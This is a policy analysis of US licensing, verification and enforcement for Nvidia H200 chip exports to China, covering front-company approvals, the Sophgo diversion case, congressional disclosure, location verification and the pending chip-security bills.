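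The effect of such a penalty depends on how much the company still needs American supplies. ZTE, which has a unit that is now an approved chip buyer, depended on American parts in 2018. It halted its main operations within weeks after BIS issued a denial order against it for breaking an earlier settlement. To get the order lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted a compliance team approved by BIS. A cloud company that already has its H200s would lose access to new ones, but it can keep running those it has without further American supplies.

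The US government has also been reluctant to use the Entity List. At the House hearing on July 14, 2026, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, criticized the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that the department had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. A buyer that doubts Washington will list anyone has less reason to keep its promises, and BIS learns less from an exporter's confirmation that no party is on the Entity List if the list is out of date.

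### What BIS can verify

The table brings together the evidence and sanctions for the five main conditions.

| Condition | Evidence BIS receives | Who supplies it | Can BIS check it independently? | Main sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | A certificate for each shipment | A US laboratory that the exporter pays | Yes, by having another laboratory test the chips before export | Penalties for shipping without a certificate or filing a false one |
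| 50 percent cap | Shipment figures for the United States and China | The exporter | Mostly, from large US buyers and BIS's own license records | Presumption of denial, and penalties if the figures are false |
| Supply for US buyers | A certification with supporting data | The exporter | Partly, but proof of diversion would require TSMC's records | Revocation of the license for unshipped chips, and penalties for a false certification |
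| Customer screening and security | Descriptions of procedures and a list of intended remote users | The Chinese buyer, through the exporter | Hardly, without a visit and login records | Penalties for an exporter that misled BIS, and listing for the buyer |
| No military use | A confirmation | The exporter, largely on the buyer's word | Partly before approval, from contracts and intelligence, but hardly afterward | Penalties for the exporter, criminal charges if willful, and listing for the buyer |

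BIS has its best chance to catch problems with customer screening and military use before it approves a license, when it can refuse the wrong buyer. Reporting on how it vetted buyers is therefore important.

### Approved buyers with empty offices

People familiar with the approvals told The New York Times that about two dozen Chinese firms have US clearance to buy or handle H200s. The newspaper visited two of the firms and reported in September 2026 that Maginfra, a server company that had won approval by July, had an office that appeared unused.

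On November 7, the Times reported on New Matrix, which had US permission to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the article, describes the company's registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, as an empty gray shell with wires hanging where the lights should be. The building's directory did not list the company. The property management office had no record of it either, according to *U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms With Empty Offices* (Times of AI, 2026), an English summary. New Matrix was 17 months old and did not respond to the newspaper.

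The Times also reported that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

| Company | Records and observation | Analysts' inference | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Matrix | Empty registered address. Two main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List since 2024, and its founder. | It may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. | That Wise Road controls it, or that it diverted any chips |
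| Maginfra | Apparently unused office. Reported overlap in patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List since 2023. | It has links to Inspur. | That Inspur controls it or would receive the chips |
| Yindun Cloud and Jiatang | Reported ownership ties to military suppliers. | None reported | That either is a military end user, or that its chips served the military |

The detail about Maginfra's patents and staff comes from *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), a short Hungarian summary of the Times reporting, so it deserves some caution. The Taiwanese account *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) stresses that the claim about a front company is the analysts' conjecture, not a government finding.

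An empty office is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another, and a young company might have a contract manufacturer build its servers. The ownership records are more worrying, because a reviewer could have found them from Washington. But New Matrix's ownership would not have barred it automatically, because the government has suspended the affiliates rule.

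New Matrix may also have faced less scrutiny because of its role. Under paragraph (dd), the exporter must describe screening procedures and physical security only at the ultimate consignee. If New Matrix was going to build servers for another company, BIS may have counted that company as the ultimate consignee. The exporter would then have had to describe only the customer's data center, even though thousands of chips could go missing from the site where New Matrix assembled the servers. BIS could close this gap by requiring the same information about every company that handles the chips.

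BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, repeated the company's argument that it makes no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, and added that China strictly limits H200 imports. In the replies Times of AI reports, neither BIS nor Rizzo explains who is behind New Matrix or whether anyone visited it before approval. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times of "a ton of concerns" that neither Commerce nor Nvidia was doing enough to ensure buyers followed the license terms.

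### How a front company passes a paper check

The Sophgo case shows how hard it can be for reviewers to detect a front company. Huawei probably used Sophgo, a smaller company, as a front to get chips from TSMC. Sophgo was a real chip designer with its own products, and it was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so checking its name against the government's lists would have found nothing. According to CNAS, the chips probably went into Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

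In 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC traced the chip to an order from Sophgo and stopped supplying Sophgo. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but by then Huawei presumably had most of the chips.

Front companies get through because screening compares names against a list, and a new company's name is not on it. For New Matrix, it would have been more useful to ask how a company with almost no public presence would sell servers full of chips that cost about $25,000 each.

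Diverted H200s would be harder to discover than the Sophgo chips in Huawei's 910B. Huawei sold the 910B, so outsiders could get one and open it. If a front company lets a military institute use its H200s over a network, outsiders have no product to take apart.

### Pressure on the reviewers

*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them also said that Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc's November 19 article quotes no reply from the Commerce Department and notes that the reporting is unverified.

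Approving a license over another department's objection is not improper in itself, because the interagency procedure allows it, subject to appeal. The important questions are whether the objections concerned particular buyers, such as Maginfra or New Matrix, and whether the departments had a fair chance to appeal. The sources' published claims don't settle either question.

Nvidia, by contrast, said on November 20 that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, "with approvals subject to strict conditions and limited volumes," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story. Both accounts can be true, because a license application can wait for months and still get a hasty review.

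Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from the spring of 2026, reports that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license at BIS, although his predecessors had rarely weighed in on individual applications. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word as well. The quality of a review therefore depends heavily on what these two political appointees want.

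The same officials also decide how hard to pursue violations. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, citing sources, that President Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in May, August and November 2026, but Lutnick and Kessler resisted. Lutnick reportedly warned that the measures would "start a trade war with China." A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations. BIS published its remote-access rule about two weeks after the November approval.

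*U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), from the small news site YAC News, makes the more serious allegation that Commerce investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Under Secretary Kessler after the company's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave that order. Both stories concern suspected smuggling through the cloud company Megaspeed, not H200 licenses, but an exporter that broke its license would face the same investigators and leadership.

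### Staff and workload

BIS expected the January rule to bring 100 additional license applications a year. The bureau handles more than 100 licenses a day, according to Transport Topics, or at least 25,000 a year, so the rule would increase the number of applications by about 0.4 percent.

The number of applications is a poor measure of the work involved. The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 11, 2026, were spread across 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each, worth roughly $1 billion at $25,000 per chip. A careful reviewer would have to examine the buyer's owners, military contracts and cloud customers, and compare the exporter's figures with the cap, while many of the other applications that arrive the same day are routine.

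According to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, which also relies on Bloomberg's reporting, BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and approvals for AI chips were taking months. The staff losses leave fewer people to check and enforce the conditions.

BIS enforcement is growing. The agency told The New York Times that it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026 and imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025. Those penalties predate the H200 conditions, so they show that BIS is willing to fine companies but not how it enforces these conditions. Annual totals also depend on a few large cases. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million for sales to Huawei.

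The new officers should help most with smuggling cases, in which the evidence is often in American warehouses, bank records and shipping documents, but they can't do much about a data center in Shanghai. BIS has traditionally posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad, including a few in Beijing and Hong Kong who cover all American technology in China. More officers there would help only if Beijing allowed more visits. At the July hearing, Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request to increase BIS's budget by $215 million, according to the website Legis1.

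### What Congress has learned

On December 22, 2025, before the rule existed, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Meeks wrote to Kessler for information about Trump's decision to allow the sales (Yang, *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, 2025). In February 2026, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

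Lutnick testified in April that no chips had gone to China. On May 5, Senator Chris Coons asked him to state within a week how many H200s the department had licensed, how many more licenses it planned and how many chips had shipped by April 30, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). By July, Congress had received a confidential list of applications. Members with access could use it to question officials about particular buyers, but they could not discuss the answers in public.

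Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release the list publicly on November 19. The committee announced the decision in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The release gave the public the answer to Senator Coons's first question six months after he asked it.

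According to the release, BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Inquisitr reports that the Defense Department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Being listed doesn't disqualify a buyer, but BIS and the Defense Department were reaching different judgments about the same companies.

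The New York Times's sources said BYD was among several companies with approval for tens of thousands of chips each, but the committee's records show approval for only 4,000 for BYD by May 11. Either BIS approved more later or the sources were wrong, and outsiders can't tell which because the published list ends in May.

BIS responded that the release showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress." Bessent said the proper chip restrictions were in place and the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast. The published figures still don't include information an outsider would need to judge compliance, such as the license terms, the remote users and the results of any end-use checks.

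### Location verification

In the simplest version of the location verification that CNAS recommends, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away and cannot be in China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key so that another computer cannot answer for it.

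This works well for catching chips that smugglers move from Southeast Asia to China. It is much less useful for the H200s that BIS has licensed, because they are supposed to be in China. If the Shanghai company moved its chips to a military institute 20 kilometers away, the minimum reply time would change by only 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide. The trusted servers would also have to be close to the chips, and therefore inside China. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it over a network.

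Beijing would probably object to a mandatory location check. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals to add tracking to chips. A mandatory check would give them another reason to keep H200s out of China.

Nvidia already offers optional location-verification software, according to Tom's Hardware, but has not publicly endorsed a requirement. The company privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that it could carry out the bill's tracking measures. Foster recalled the reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm the account. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia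 is a member, had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

### The pending bills

The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027.

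Instead of a location signal, Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site or accept companies' own statements about where the chips are. Company statements would add little for China, where BIS already relies on what the buyer tells the exporter. Audits would be more useful, but American auditors would have the same trouble getting access as BIS's own officers. The bill also applies to future exports and transfers, so it probably would not cover H200s that stay with the buyers who already have them.

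The AI Overwatch Act would instead strengthen Congress by letting lawmakers see the buyers' names before the chips shipped. Congress would have 30 days to block a license, which is little time to investigate a company like New Matrix, though an aide could at least look up its owners.

Both bills still depend on the annual defense bill. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on December 7 that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass the chip legislation without delay. Until the bills become law, BIS decides how much to check and how much to tell Congress.
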